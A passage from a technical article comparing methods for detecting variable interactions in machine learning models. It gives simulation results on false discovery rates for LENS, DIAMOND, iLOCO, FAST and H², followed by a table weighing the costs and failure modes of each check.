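Gao and Sun compared LENS with iLOCO, FAST, DIAMOND and the simulated additive null for H². *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIAMOND, which is designed to limit the expected false discovery proportion. DIAMOND adds an artificial copy of each variable, called a knockoff. Knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real variables but carry no additional information about the outcome. DIAMOND trains one model on the real variables and knockoffs together, then removes main effects from its interaction scores. Pairs that include a knockoff cannot be real interactions, so DIAMOND uses their scores to set the cutoff. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ten functions, DIAMOND kept the expected false discovery proportion within its 20% target for every type of model.

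Gao and Sun's data sets had 20,000 cases and 50 variables. One design had no interactions and another had three. In a third, only x1 and x2 interacted, but x3 was a noisy copy of x1 and x4 a noisy copy of x2, each with a correlation of 0.9. The results are averages over 20 data sets per design, and FDP is the false discovery proportion:

| Method | No interactions: data sets with a false pair | Three interactions: pairs kept | Three interactions: FDP | Correlated copies: FDP | Correlated copies: true pair found |
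|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 10% | 3.0 | 1% | 67% | 100% |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 3.0 | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 90% | 4.0 | 18% | 35% | 55% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 65% | 3.6 | 14% | 12% | 20% |
| H² with simulated null | 100% | 73.5 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| iLOCO, retraining | 45% | 399.1 | 98% | 99% | 85% |
| iLOCO, minipatches | 100% | 487.6 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
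| FAST | 30% | 20.0 | 85% | 48% | 100% |

DIAMOND found 93% of the true pairs in the design with three interactions, and every other method found all of them. The methods differed mainly in how many false pairs they also found.

Most of the false pairs from H² were again pairs of irrelevant variables. H² for these pairs varies widely between fits, so the normal approximation is poor. This is a reason not to use H² with that approximation, but artificial additive outcomes might work better with interaction energy. With retraining, iLOCO compares four separately trained models, and random differences between them can look like an interaction.

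DIAMOND's false pairs have a different cause. In the data without interactions, 96% of the false pairs from XGBoost consisted of two variables that both had main effects. The model had represented a small part of these curved main effects as an interaction between the two variables. A knockoff has no main effect, so it cannot reproduce this mistake and is a poor control for it. Friedman and Popescu's artificial outcomes are a better control because they keep the main effects.

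LENS reported no false pairs on the ten functions that Chen and colleagues had used. With XGBoost, it found 62% of the true pairs, compared with 31% for DIAMOND. Among interactions larger than 2% of the function's spread, the figures are 91% and 45%, but that cutoff matches LENS's own minimum interaction size.

The minimum affects the results much more than the significance level does. Changing the level from 1% to 20% did not change any of LENS's lists on simulated data. Halving the 2% minimum produced false pairs in about a third of the XGBoost runs without interactions. Raising it to 5% reduced the share of larger interactions found from 91% to 64%. Analysts should therefore set the minimum to the smallest interaction that matters for their purpose. An insurer, for example, might ignore changes of less than 1% in the claim rate.

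### Two models that learn the same copies

When variables have correlated copies, two XGBoost models learn the same false pairs, so replication cannot remove them. LENS usually kept three pairs: the true one and two that replaced x1 or x2 with its copy. With the neural network, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across different numbers of variables. DIAMOND had lower false discovery proportions partly because it sometimes returned no pairs. With the neural network, it kept only 0.6 pairs on average and missed the true pair in 80% of the data sets.

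Raising the minimum size to 10% of the spread in predictions removed nearly all the false pairs, but LENS then missed 84% of the larger interactions on the ten benchmark functions. Gao and Sun suggest, but have not tested, that using a different algorithm for the second model would probably remove the copies, along with any true interaction that only one of the algorithms can learn.

A subgroup refit would make the same mistake if the analyst used a copy, such as x4, as the moderator. Among cases with x4 = z, the average of x2 is 0.9z, so the slope of x1 is also 0.9z. The slope changes with x4 even though x4 has no effect, and new data would show the same pattern.

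A single regression that includes all the competing product terms can separate them. In Gao and Sun's simulation, the coefficient of x1x2 should be about 1, and those of x1x4 and x3x2 about 0. With 20,000 cases and noise of 0.25, the standard errors would be about 0.005, small enough to distinguish the terms clearly. With 100 cases and noise of 1, the standard error for x1x2 would be about 0.3, and x1x4 and x3x2 would be much harder to rule out. This method works only if the analyst has measured the right variable and knows roughly what form the interaction takes.

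### Choosing between the refits

The table compares the checks when applied to an interaction from a black-box model. A large fit means training another flexible model.

| Check | What stays fixed | Errors it can catch | Errors it can share with the black box | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup refit on new outcomes | The simple model and the cut points | Noise in the training data | Correlated copies; curves that look like interactions, if the refit uses straight lines | Two or more small fits per pair, and new cases |
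| Additive Groves | The algorithm and the training data | Interactions that do not improve predictions | Failure to find weak interactions; confusion between copies | One large fit per pair |
| Simulated additive outcomes | The algorithm, the inputs and the additive fit | Scores that arise without any interaction | Correlated copies | About 100 large fits, or 63,000 for rank-based tests of 1,225 pairs |
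| iLOCO | The algorithm and the cases | Interactions that do not improve predictions | Confusion between copies | One large fit per variable and per pair, or thousands of small models |
| Added regression term | The other terms in the regression | Interactions that the regression does not need | Noise, if the cases are the same; curves that look like interactions | One small fit per pair |
| Gaussian-process test | Flexible main effects and the other pairs | Curves that look like interactions | Chance patterns, if the cases are the same | One test per pair, slow with many cases |
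| DIAMOND | The algorithm and the training data | Scores that arise from correlated inputs | Main effects spread over a pair | One large fit with twice as many variables, and a method for making knockoffs |
| LENS | The algorithm and its settings | Noise in one training set | Systematic errors of the algorithm, including correlated copies | Two large fits for any number of pairs, each with a third of the data |

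LENS tested 1,225 pairs in about four minutes on one graphics processor, so it suits a search through many candidates. A subgroup refit suits the few pairs that remain, because the analyst can examine the shape of each effect and choose the controls. Both methods can use the same evaluation cases. LENS uses their input values but not their outcomes, so the outcomes are still unused when the analyst refits the selected pairs within subgroups.
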